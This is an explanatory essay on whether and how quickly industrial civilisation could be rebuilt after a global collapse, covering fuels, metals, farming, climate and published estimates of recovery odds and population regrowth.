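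A historical tree of inventions can overstate what survivors would need, because some earlier inventions weren't necessary for later ones. Gas lamps preceded electric ones, for example, but survivors could make light bulbs without first building a gasworks. The tree can also understate the difficulty of rebuilding, because a single entry for "steel" stands for mines, furnaces and thousands of skills.

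### How many people modern technology needs

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it would take to maintain present-day technology, and guessed between 100 million and one billion. The upper figure covers roughly the populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his reasons for the lower figure: civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and even a speciality with only 500 people has to train about 20 a year and needs teachers to do it.

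In *The Tasmania Effect*, the political scientist Farrell (2010) connected Stross's question with the theory that small populations lose skills, but warned that the theory seemed to rest more on models than on evidence. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* uses a different method to reach a figure of about 600 million people. It adds together an American population of 400 million, 100 million people abroad who make goods for the United States, and another 100 million who supply those workers.

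Both methods count the people who take part in the present economy, not the minimum number who could run one. A smaller society could do without civil aviation, or make one model of car instead of hundreds. But some costs hardly fall with population. A $10 billion chip factory costs $100 per person in a country of 100 million and $10,000 per person in a city of one million, not counting the factories that supply it.

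Older technology needs fewer people. In 1851 Great Britain had about 21 million people and made its own steam engines, railways and machine tools, although it imported all its cotton and much of its food. Older chips were simpler too. A few decades ago chipmakers used only a handful of elements, and in the early 2000s chips had three or four layers of copper wiring, compared with 20 today.

East Germany shows how hard it is for a small country to keep up in microelectronics. It had fewer than 17 million people when it unveiled its own one-megabit memory chip in 1988. Despite spending enormous sums and using smuggled Western equipment, it made few of the chips and remained years behind Western and Japanese firms.

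Stross's range is therefore a poor guide to recovery, which requires only mid-twentieth-century technology. The first integrated circuits date from the late 1950s, so a society could recover without making any chips. It would probably need well below 100 million people, but nobody has a good estimate.

### Harvests without industry

A society short of food can't spare many people for factories, so rebuilding industry depends heavily on how much food farms can produce without it. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) modelled a worldwide loss of electricity, which a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyberattacks or a severe pandemic might cause. They compared crop yields in places around the world that use different amounts of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, adjusting for climate and soil. They then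 estimated how yields would change if farmers everywhere lost all four.

In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel for their machines but only about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser. Later they have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticide left, and rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
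| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses could reach 75% in parts of central Europe. They average about 26% in Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs.

The real losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seed supply and farmers' knowledge, and it assumes that farmers could get enough hand tools and working animals. Places with little machinery today have people who know how to farm without it, whereas an Iowa farmer would have to learn. An earlier study that assumed a return to pre-industrial yields estimated a fall of about 60%. However, animals now eat much of the world's maize and soy, so people could eat a larger share of what was left.

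Countries that import food would also receive less of it from abroad. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied these yield losses to a trade model and found that most countries would lose between 25 and 50% of their wheat imports. The model assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest, but governments with hungry citizens might well export less.

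### When a little damage stops a lot of industry

Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industry but reduce industrial output by about 25%. They worked out the damage from likely targets. They estimated the knock-on effects from past cases ranging from hurricanes to the Second World War, as Jehn explains in Existential Crunch's *End time economics*.

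Postwar Germany fits this pattern, but its output recovered within a few years, so the estimate is better evidence of a severe interruption than of a permanent loss. The estimate is also uncertain because nuclear weapons have never damaged several major industrial regions at once.

How badly a country would suffer also depends on what it makes at home. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) suggests that the United States might keep most of its industry running without trade, because that industry is so varied. But the scenario assumes that factories and power lines are undamaged. Even with these intact, American chipmakers could not replace their Dutch lithography machines when the machines wore out.

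### Does technology make collapse more likely?

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that continued technological development may eventually make civilisation so fragile that a shock big enough to destroy it becomes almost certain. The argument begins with a system that needs every one of its components to work. If component i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is:

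1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

With 100 components that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63% chance of failing.

Manheim thinks a whole civilisation can collapse this way only if three more things are true. People must be unable to return to simpler systems. Failures must be rare enough that people keep building until the systems are too complex to replace. And failures must spread or have a common cause. Manheim also expects companies to spend too little on preventing this, because a company that fails loses only its own business, while others bear the rest of the damage.

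Markets provide alternatives, but these protect a system less when they share dependencies with what they replace. If each of the 100 components has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the system's chance of failing drops from 63% to about 1%. If half of each component's risk comes from something that its backup also depends on, the chance is about 40%. Carmakers discovered such a dependence in 2011, when the tsunami in Japan shut a factory that made a pigment for metallic paint. They had several paint suppliers, but all of them bought the pigment from that factory.

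Recent shocks mostly support the reply:

- In March 2022 Russia's invasion stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the neon used in chipmaking. Prices soared, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled neon and bought more from Asia, and they kept working.
- Germany lost its main supplier of natural gas the same year. Chemical companies cut production sharply, but total industrial output fell very little.
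- Carmakers ran short of cheap chips in 2021 and built millions fewer cars than planned. They also simplified, with some selling cars without heated seats, while Tesla rewrote software so that it could use different chips.

Finding a substitute can still be slow when a part has to meet an exact specification. In October 2025 a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments over the chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies of simple chips, and Honda had to halt production at a factory in Mexico. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters showing that customers suffer most when they lose a specialised input.

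In all these cases, companies could turn to places that the shock hadn't affected. After a worldwide loss of electricity there might be no such places, and people would have to rely more on stocks and simpler methods. Manheim's farming example suggests that returning to simpler methods may be difficult, because farms throw out old equipment and experienced workers retire. A farm that loses its computer-controlled irrigation may no longer have the pumps or the people to water its fields any other way.

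## The fuels, metals and leftovers available to a second industrialisation

People who return to simpler methods still need fuel and metal, and industry has already used much of what was easiest to reach. The astronomer Fred Hoyle called high technology a "one-shot affair". He argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that once the coal, oil and high-grade ores had gone, no species, however able, could get back to advanced technology.

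Hoyle was replying to the idea that another intelligent species would take over if humans failed. His argument fits human survivors less well, because they would be living among the remains of cities that would probably have rusted away long before another such species evolved. He also thought people had used up the coal and oil or soon would, which hasn't happened.

### Coal near the surface

Survivors would need coal that they could reach without modern machines. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2024*, miners could still recover about 104.6 billion short tons (95 billion tonnes) by surface mining in the United States. The table compares this with British output in 1850, which Rodriguez puts at about 50 million tons.

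| State | Recoverable surface coal, billion short tons | Main kinds of coal | Years it would last at Britain's 1850 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 38.4 | Sub-bituminous and lignite | 770 |
| Wyoming | 10.9 | Sub-bituminous | 220 |
| Illinois | 10.0 | Bituminous | 200 |
| Texas | 8.9 | Lignite | 180 |
| Kentucky | 7.2 | Bituminous | 140 |
| All states | 104.6 | | 2,100 |

American surface mines produced 306 million short tons of coal in 2024, according to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends 1980-2024* (2025). At that rate the surface coal would last about 340 years, compared with 140 at the 2010 rate.

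These estimates could be too high. According to EIA's *U.S. Coal Reserves* (2025), the agency excludes coal that is off limits or that miners would have to leave behind, but doesn't consider whether the rest would be worth the cost of mining. Past estimates have sometimes shrunk. International Coal News reports that Britain's first survey, in the nineteenth century, found enough coal for 900 years, and that a much later estimate found enough for only 12.

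IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts world coal output in 2025 at 9.1 billion tonnes, equal to the record, with China producing more than half. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023) cites estimates that the world's recoverable fossil fuels contain one to three trillion tonnes of carbon. People now burn about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so these fuels would last roughly one to three centuries at the present rate. A collapse in the next few decades would therefore leave plenty of coal, but a collapse two hundred years from now might not, unless people had switched to other energy sources by then.

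Modern surface mines use explosives and enormous diesel or electric machines, so "surface-minable" coal isn't necessarily easy to dig by hand. The yield from hand digging depends heavily on the thickness of the seam. Suppose that 20 metres of soil and soft rock cover the coal, and that a labourer can shift 10 cubic metres a day. A day's clearing uncovers about 13 tonnes of coal if the seam is 20 metres thick, as some in Wyoming are, but only about 0.65 tonnes if it is one metre thick. Survivors could also dig where miners had already exposed the coal, though many pits would flood once the pumps stopped.

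Location and quality are bigger problems than quantity. Montana's coal would be no use to survivors in Europe without ships and railways to move it. Most western American coal is also unsuitable for making coke, the hard, baked coal that ironmakers put in blast furnaces. The Kentucky broadcaster WDRB reports that 29 of the active mines on federal land produce coal for power stations and only three, all in Alabama, produce it for steelmaking. Ironmakers can also use anthracite, a hard coal. Pennsylvania's ironmakers burned it in their furnaces in the 1840s, and the state still has about 414 million short tons that could be mined from the surface.

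### Oil that needs an oil industry

Hoyle's argument works better for oil. In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania at a depth of only 21 metres, but companies have since drained many of the shallow fields. Dartnell, a British astrobiologist who has written about rebuilding technology, thinks the best remaining sites need high-tech machinery, according to Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?*. If so, survivors who wanted oil to build an advanced industry would already need one to extract it.

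Offshore crews may have to drill through several kilometres of rock beneath more than a kilometre of water, while controlling the pressure so that the well doesn't blow out. Shale oil sits in rock with such tiny pores that it hardly flows, so crews drill sideways through the rock and force in water and sand to crack it. Both methods need very hard drill bits, high-pressure pumps, sensors and a lot of steel pipe.

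Survivors could still get small amounts of oil. Hundreds of thousands of old American wells yield a few barrels a day, many of them with simple pumps. Survivors could manage without oil for a long time, since Britain had factories and railways before Drake drilled his well. Later they would need substitutes for the pesticides and plastics now made from crude oil. Chemists once made many such products from coal tar, and Rodriguez describes how heating wood in a sealed container gives methanol, acetone, acetic acid and pitch.

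### Industry without fossil fuels

In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Dartnell asked the harder question of whether a society could industrialise on a planet with no fossil fuels at all. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

The main difficulty in industrialising without fossil fuels is getting enough heat. In an extract in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, Dartnell points out that people need a lot of it to smelt metal, make glass and artificial fertiliser, and roast the ingredients of concrete. Movement is easier to power. He imagines a society that starts with simple windmills and waterwheels, connects them to generators, and later runs electric trains and trams.

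Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy of all kinds each year, and the average American about 90,000. A country would therefore need an impractical number of such windmills to live as people do now, though a workshop could do a lot with one.

In an extract in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell considers using mirrors to concentrate sunlight. He thinks it would be hard to reach the temperature of a blast furnace this way, and mirrors work well only in sunny places. He concludes that people would have few good options other than burning something.

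Ironmakers use carbon both to heat ore, which is mostly iron combined with oxygen, and to remove the oxygen. Scrap has already been through this process, so survivors with enough electricity could melt it instead. A modern electric furnace needs about 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne. In principle, a one-megawatt water turbine running all year could melt about 17,500 tonnes, roughly as much iron as England made annually in the early eighteenth century. Early furnaces would waste more power, and survivors would first have to build the turbine.

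Survivors couldn't make solar panels early on, because that takes very pure silicon and much of the chip industry's equipment. *The Poor Woman's Energy* describes the first practical silicon cell, which Bell Laboratories unveiled in 1954, as an offshoot of semiconductor research. Survivors could use salvaged panels for decades but not replace them. A simpler option is to boil water with sunlight. The French inventor Augustin Mouchot expected Europe to run out of coal, so he began experimenting with solar heat in 1860 and tried to power a steam engine with it (Cabinet, 2002).

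Dartnell also doubts that anyone would develop steam engines without cheap coal. In a passage reposted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he asks whether inventors could afford to test wasteful prototypes. Thomas Newcomen's early eighteenth-century engine was wasteful because it heated and then cooled its cylinder on every stroke (*The Triumvirate*, 2021). But Dartnell's objection is weaker for survivors with a textbook, who could start with a better design, than for people who have never heard of a steam engine. Those survivors could also burn wood, as most American locomotives did until after the middle of the nineteenth century.

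Survivors could run vehicles on wood gas. Wood heated with too little air to burn completely gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which can run an ordinary petrol engine. Many Europeans drove on wood gas during the fuel shortages of the Second World War.

### How much forest a million tonnes of iron needs

Brazil shows that people can make iron with charcoal on an industrial scale. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, describes Dartnell's account of how its ironmakers get their charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. The land this takes can be estimated from the energy needed:

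1. Steelmakers use about 20 gigajoules of energy per tonne of steel, according to Low-tech Magazine (2024). As a rough guide, assume the same for a tonne of iron.
2. A tonne of charcoal holds about 30 gigajoules, so a tonne of iron needs about 0.67 tonnes of charcoal.
3. If it takes four tonnes of dry wood to make one tonne of charcoal, each tonne of iron needs about 2.7 tonnes of wood.
4. A million tonnes of iron a year therefore needs 2.7 million tonnes of wood a year.

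The area depends on how fast the trees grow. The table assumes 20 tonnes of dry wood per hectare per year for a good eucalyptus plantation and five for woodland in a cooler climate. The last row assumes that survivors' first furnaces burn four times as much charcoal.

| Furnaces and trees | Wood per tonne of iron | Forest for a million tonnes of iron a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient furnaces, eucalyptus | 2.7 tonnes | 1,300 km² |
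| Efficient furnaces, cool woodland | 2.7 tonnes | 5,300 km² |
| Crude furnaces, cool woodland | 10.7 tonnes | 21,000 km² |

The last area is about the size of Wales. In 1850 Britain made a little over two million tonnes of iron. Making that much with charcoal would have required about a fifth of its land with crude furnaces, or about a twentieth with efficient ones.

Charcoal could therefore support a country like Victorian Britain, but not the present world. People now smelt about 1.3 billion tonnes of iron a year. Doing that with charcoal would take about 1.7 million square kilometres of eucalyptus plantations, or seven times the area of the United Kingdom, even with efficient furnaces. Making bricks, glass and cement would take more wood still, so Dartnell thinks a charcoal economy would work only for a fairly small population. Charcoal also crumbles more easily than coke, so ironmakers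 can't stack it as high, and their furnaces have to be smaller.

### Metal in the cities

Hoyle's argument is weakest for metals. Miners have dug up many of the richest copper ores, but most of that copper is still in wires, pipes and machines, where it is far purer than any ore. Iron ore is still plentiful, with huge deposits near the surface in Australia and Brazil.

Steel is also abundant. Low-tech Magazine reports that annual production has grown tenfold since 1950, to nearly 1.9 billion tonnes. If survivors could salvage one year's production, it would equal more than 800 years of British iron output at the 1850 rate.

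Survivors would have limited time to salvage steel, because it rusts. Suppose bare steel loses 0.03 millimetres a year from each side, a plausible rate in a temperate, inland climate. A car panel one millimetre thick would rust away in about 17 years, and a steel plate 20 millimetres thick in about 330. Rodriguez says some iron and steel objects could last thousands of years, but that would take unusually dry or protected conditions. Steel inside concrete lasts longer than bare steel, but survivors would have to break the concrete to get it. Rust is a kind of iron ore, so people could still get iron from a rusted city, but they would have to smelt it.

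Other metals would last better, since copper and aluminium corrode slowly and gold hardly at all. Metals that manufacturers use in tiny amounts, such as the tungsten and cobalt in cutting tools or the rare metals in electronics, would be the most difficult to recover because they would be scattered across a huge number of rusting machines. Mixed scrap is also a problem, because even a little copper can make steel crack when workers shape it hot, and a blacksmith has no way to remove the copper.

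### Fertiliser and acid

Crops need nitrogen, potassium and phosphorus. Farmers can get nitrogen from manure or by growing beans and clover, and potassium from wood ash. Rodriguez thinks phosphorus, which no other element can replace, is the hardest of the three to obtain because so much of it washes off fields.

On a small scale, farmers can replace lost phosphorus by spreading crushed bones. A hectare that yields 1.5 tonnes of wheat loses about five kilograms of phosphorus a year in the grain, and replacing it would take roughly the bones of one cow. Few farms could supply that many bones, so survivors would also have to return manure and human waste to the fields. To farm on an industrial scale, they would need phosphate rock. Rodriguez says there is enough for at least several centuries, but most known reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so most countries would depend on long-distance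 trade.

Sulphuric acid makes the phosphorus in bone easier for plants to absorb and has many other industrial uses. Rodriguez says that people have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could instead roast pyrite (fool's gold), which is common but takes more chemistry to use.

Rodriguez estimates that one farm worker with good seeds, crop rotation, fertiliser and simple machinery could feed five other people. This may be optimistic, since about a fifth of British workers farmed in 1851 and the country still imported much of its food.

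### Seeds, machines and books

Survivors who inherited domesticated crops would have to keep growing them, because most seeds die within years or decades unless they stay cold and dry. Many modern hybrid crops also don't breed true, so farmers can't rely on saving their seed. Rodriguez suggests looking for older varieties in seed vaults, but survivors would have to know where the vaults were and be able to reach them.

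People have made useful machines from very poor materials. Rodriguez describes a machinist in the 1980s who built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and many hobbyists have since followed his instructions. During the Second World War, prisoners made radios with razor blades, pencils and cigarette-packet foil. People in the Bosnian War built floating generators from car alternators. All these makers had grown up with the technology and knew what they were trying to build. The first survivors of a collapse would know this too, but their great-grandchildren might not.

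Books could help those later generations. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She thinks books could last for centuries there. Many survivors would live far from these libraries, but one traveller could bring back a manual worth copying.

Rodriguez uses concrete to show why books matter. People mostly lost the ability to build with it after the fall of Rome and didn't fully regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing. She says the Romans didn't have the books that modern civilisation has. But the Roman architect Vitruvius wrote down how to mix volcanic ash and lime to make a mortar that sets under water, and copies of his book survived the Middle Ages. To use the recipe, readers also needed suitable ash, money and a reason to put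 up large buildings. Dartnell has a similar worry about his own proposals, which assume survivors can build efficient turbines and engines.

### What a longer gap would change

The balance between missing resources and useful leftovers depends on how long ago industry stopped. The table is a rough guide for a temperate country.

| Time since industry stopped | What survivors could still use | What they would mostly have lost |
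|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Lathes, vehicles running on wood gas, solar panels, experienced workers | Usable petrol and many medicines |
| 100 years | Thick steel, copper, aluminium, books kept dry | Vehicles, electronics, wooden houses, anyone who had worked in industry |
| 1,000 years | Copper, rusted iron, stone, any books that people had recopied | Nearly all machines and original paper |

Trees would grow back on abandoned fields, so a smaller population would have more wood per person a century after the collapse than a decade after it. The remaining coal would still be in the ground. Metal would also be available, but the people who could explain the machines would die long before it was gone.

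The best time for survivors to start smelting ore would therefore be while scrap was still plentiful, when they would need it least. Modern survivors would have far more scrap than villagers in post-Roman Britain did, so they might put off learning to smelt even longer.

### Farming in a warmer climate

Rodriguez published her study more than two years after drafting it, and added that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and waiting for the climate to improve would then be hopeless because temperatures wouldn't return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

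Halstead's figures suggest that warming this extreme is unlikely. He puts the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels, with a 5% chance of 4°C and a chance of 6°C well below 1%. If people burned all the recoverable fossil fuels, the most likely warming would be 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C. He finds it hard to see how that would happen.

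Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics, but that it is hard to see how it could directly cause civilisation to collapse. A rich country can breed new crops, irrigate fields and import food after a bad harvest, but people who had already lost their industry might be unable to do any of this. Warming that wouldn't cause a collapse could therefore still hold back recovery.

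The dangers from climate change and lost coal are also connected. A collapse soon would stop most emissions, leaving a moderately warmer world with plenty of coal. A collapse after people had burned nearly all the fossil fuels would leave survivors with extreme heat and little coal. Clover (2022), in *What We Owe the Future*, notes that this is part of why MacAskill argues that people should leave easily reached fossil fuels in the ground.

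Nobody knows how warm the climate would have to be to prevent farming. Survivors could move towards the poles, though the soils there are often poor. A stable climate may matter as much as a cool one, since people took up farming only after the climate settled at the end of the last ice age. Halstead expects sea level to rise by about 10 metres over 10,000 years, which would flood many ports and much of the scrap in coastal cities.

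### Which shortages could stop a recovery

A shortage of any of the materials on Hoyle's list seems unlikely to prevent a recovery from a collapse this century. Survivors could use coal or wood in place of oil, pyrite in place of volcanic sulphur, and scrap in place of rich ores. Each substitute takes more labour or works less well, so shortages would slow the recovery. A lack of phosphate rock would limit harvests, but farmers could recycle much of the phosphorus they had.

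Land looks like a more serious limit, especially in places without coal. The same hectare can't grow wheat for people, hay for horses and trees for charcoal. A society with poor harvests would have to use most of its land and workers to feed itself, leaving little of either for making iron. An extreme climate could make this permanent. Even good land would not be enough if nobody could build an efficient furnace or engine.

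Rodriguez expects the leftovers to help more than the lost resources hurt. But she guesses that the two together would make recovery 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast, a range centred on no effect. She is less confident about a civilisation that collapsed many times, because each recovery would use up more of what was left.

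## Estimates of whether and how fast industry would return

Rodriguez combines five guesses, including the one about leftovers and lost resources, to estimate how long people would take to rebuild industry. When she published the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably "substantially wrong". The draft is still useful because she gives a number for almost every step, so readers can see which steps matter most.

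### How long Rodriguez thinks recovery would take

Rodriguez imagines a collapse so deep that survivors lose farming as well as industry. She expects them to farm again within years if the climate is suitable, so nearly all of the delay comes between farming and industry. She assumes that the right conditions for industrialisation arise at random, and considers two average waits:

- Best case: 10,000 years, roughly how long people had farmed before Britain industrialised.
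- Pessimistic case: 90,000 years. Britain would then have been lucky, because only 10% of "re-run" histories would have produced an industrial revolution so soon.

These are waits for people starting with nothing. Rodriguez then estimates how much faster survivors would be.

| What would change the pace | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods and missing resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
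| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing the two waiting times by the combined speed-up gives 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

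The weakest step is the factor for institutions, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the combined speed-up would be between 0.5 and 9, so recovery could be slower than the first industrialisation. The best case would become 1,100 to 18,000 years. She argues that institutions and values can outlast machines, and that people would have got through the Middle Ages much faster if they had applied the scientific method. But foragers would have no courts, banks or universities, and the scientific method could survive in books, which she counts separately.

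Rodriguez's factor for knowledge looks too low. It implies that all the knowledge in surviving books and people's memories would at most halve the time industry takes to return. Soviet engineers copied the B-29 faster than Boeing had developed it. Across a whole economy, knowing what to invent could save far more time than that. If so, her combined speed-up could still be about right, but for different reasons.

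The ranges are also too narrow, because Rodriguez divides only the average waits. By her figures, the wait without leftovers has a 90% chance of falling between 500 and 30,000 years in the best case, and between 4,400 and 280,000 in the pessimistic one. Dividing the shortest waits by the largest speed-up and the longest by the smallest gives 6 to 11,000 years and 50 to 100,000 years, respectively. Dividing a random wait by a speed-up therefore gives impossible results for the shortest waits. Nobody could build an industrial economy from foraging in six years, because building factories takes time even in perfect conditions.

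One reader of Rodriguez's draft suggests about 200 years instead, with up to 100 for survivors to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 to copy the machines and diagrams around them. The reader argues that inventing things took most of the time in the past, and that ancient rulers would have paid for a great deal of research if they had known it would lead to cannons and aeroplanes. This is plausible for survivors who keep books and have food to spare. But people in post-Roman Britain gave up the potter's wheel for almost 300 years although potters across the Channel still used it, so survivors may be slow to copy useful things even when they can see them.

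### Adding up the stages

A cruder method is to add up how long each stage took in the past. People in the Near East took about 2,000 years to get from their first attempts at growing crops to established farming. Complex states then took about 2,500 years to develop, the typical figure in Wand and Hoyer's study. Western Europe took about 500 years to become rich and industrial, counting from about 1500, when the share of workers in farming began to fall. The total is about 5,000 years, or 6,500 with Wand and Hoyer's looser definition of the second stage.

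This sum falls within Rodriguez's pessimistic range, but the agreement is weak evidence because the sum leaves out both the time survivors would save by using books, seeds and scrap and the waits between stages. People existed for at least 200,000 years before they farmed. The first states appeared about 5,000 years ago, and for most of the time since, no society was moving toward industry.

The estimate for the last stage is the least reliable, because it rests on a single case and its 500 years start when western Europe was already changing. The sum is better read as a rough guide to how long development takes when nothing goes badly wrong.

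### From years to odds

Rodriguez estimates the odds of recovery by comparing her waiting times with the risk that humans die out first from a natural cause, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano. She takes the risk from a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who calculated upper limits on it from how long humans have already survived. Using the record of the whole genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, they estimate that the risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

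Rodriguez doesn't state a formula, but her figures fit a race between two random events. If industry takes T years to arrive on average and extinction takes E years, the chance that industry comes first is:

E / (E + T)

With T at 33,000 and E at 870,000, this is 870,000 / 903,000, or 96.3%. With T at 100, it is 99.99%. Rodriguez gives a range of 97 to 99.99%, and the small difference at the lower end comes from rounding the slowest speed-up from 2.7 to 3.

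The same formula can be applied to a higher natural risk. The record for *Homo sapiens* alone is shorter, so it sets a looser upper limit on the risk. From it, Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

| Natural extinction risk per year | Industry takes 100 years | 3,700 years | 33,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
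| 1 in 14,000 | 99.3% | 79% | 30% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99.9% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 96% |

The figures in the bottom row are probably the most realistic, because these risks are upper limits and the longest record gives the lowest limit. Most of that record also comes from small populations without industry, as the survivors would be. But it doesn't cover dangers that people create, such as an engineered disease that keeps circulating after the collapse.

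A larger problem is that the formula allows only two endings, recovery and natural extinction. Rodriguez assumes that industrialisation is equally likely in every year, so a society that avoids extinction for long enough is certain to industrialise. This rules out permanent stagnation, the outcome she set out to study. A 10% chance of some obstacle that survivors could never overcome would lower the 96% to about 87%, and a 30% chance would lower it to 67%.

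Rodriguez does discuss how people might get stuck. In a food productivity trap, farmers know too little to feed a larger population, and a small population produces few new ideas. Families with barely enough to eat also can't risk a harvest on an experiment. She thinks survivors would escape because they could read about crop rotation and fertiliser, but lists the trap among the reasons she might be wrong. Another reader of her draft adds more possible obstacles:

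- A disease that stops people from living close together.
- The loss of the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize.
- Economic growth so slow that population growth uses up all of it.

Survivors might also reject the technology that had ruined them. Rodriguez doubts this would last, because every group would have to reject it for good, and any group that didn't would gain an advantage. The same reasoning applies to most obstacles. Industry needs to restart in only one region, just as it first began in Britain, so a local famine, war or taboo can't block it forever. Only a worldwide obstacle, such as an extreme climate or the loss of all the main grains, could block it permanently.

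Rodriguez later became more pessimistic, but she didn't revise the odds.

### Two philosophers' judgements

In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from a collapse at 95% or more with present natural resources. He thinks it would be below 90% if people had already used up the easily reached fossil fuels, which would at least double the chance of failure.

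These are personal judgements rather than calculations, but they have an advantage over Rodriguez's odds because the 5% can cover any reason for failing to recover, including stagnation. The drop below 90% seems reasonable, since charcoal could replace coal only where people had land to spare. The size of the drop is hard to judge because nobody has seen a society industrialise without fossil fuels.

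Toby Ord also thinks recovery is likely. In *The Precipice* (2020) he points out that isolated peoples have established civilisation independently at least seven times. He expects rebuilding to be easier, because survivors would have domesticated plants and animals and could reforge iron from old railings instead of smelting ore. The seven cases are good evidence that farmers would form states again, but much weaker evidence that industry would return, because none of those early civilisations industrialised before contact with the others.

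The optimistic estimates are not independent. Rodriguez worked under Lewis Dartnell's supervision, thanks MacAskill for guidance on the larger project, and takes her estimate of extinction risk from a paper that Ord co-wrote. Agreement among these estimates should therefore count for less than if three separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

### Would the population grow back?

These forecasts mostly assume that survivors would have enough children to rebuild the population. Two chapters in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) question whether the population would grow back.

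*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023), a working version of a chapter, defines recovery as the return of the population to the level it would otherwise have reached. It compares three economic models of how people decide how many children to have. The table shows what each model implies if half the world's people die.

| Model | What decides family size | Land and machines survive | Half the land and machines are lost too |
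|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Ideas about the right number of children | Stays at half | Stays at half |
| Malthusian | Income, which depends on limited natural resources | Recovers fully | Stays at half |
| Barro-Becker | Income, and the earnings parents give up to raise children | Falls below half | Stays at half |

In the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, each survivor of a disaster has more land and so can support more children, until the land is full again. The economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro added the cost of parents' time. Wages rise after a disaster because workers are scarce, so an hour spent with a child costs more in lost pay. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard values into this model, the population partly recovered if a disaster killed fewer than about 13% of people, but shrank further if it killed more.

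In the last column, people, land and machines all fall by half, so each survivor has as much to work with as before and no economic reason to have more children. In a summary of the published chapter, Alexandrie says this holds in the Malthusian model only if the disaster also destroys natural resources. Many disasters wouldn't do that. A nuclear war, for example, might destroy half of all factories but leave most farmland usable.

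The models are more informative about the size of the future population than about whether industry would return. Half the present population would still be about four billion people, far more than mid-twentieth-century technology needs. Alexandrie and Eden also ignore the effect of population on technical progress and warn against taking the Barro-Becker results too literally.

A deeper collapse might make population regrowth more likely. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility because industry has loosened the limits that land once set. Survivors without industry would face those limits again, and their population might recover as Europe's eventually did after the Black Death. But it would grow only to the number that the land could feed with surviving techniques. The world had about one billion people in 1800. A population could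 recover to the limit set by land and stay there for thousands of years without industry.

The other chapter is about population decline without a catastrophe. A working version, *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023), calculates that if women everywhere had 1.66 children on average, as American women did in 2020, births would fall from about 140 million a year to below 20 million by 2345 and below 10 million by 2445. At East Asia's level of 1.2 children, they would fall below 10 million by 2280. Since the 1950 birth cohort, the average number of children per woman has dropped below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them.

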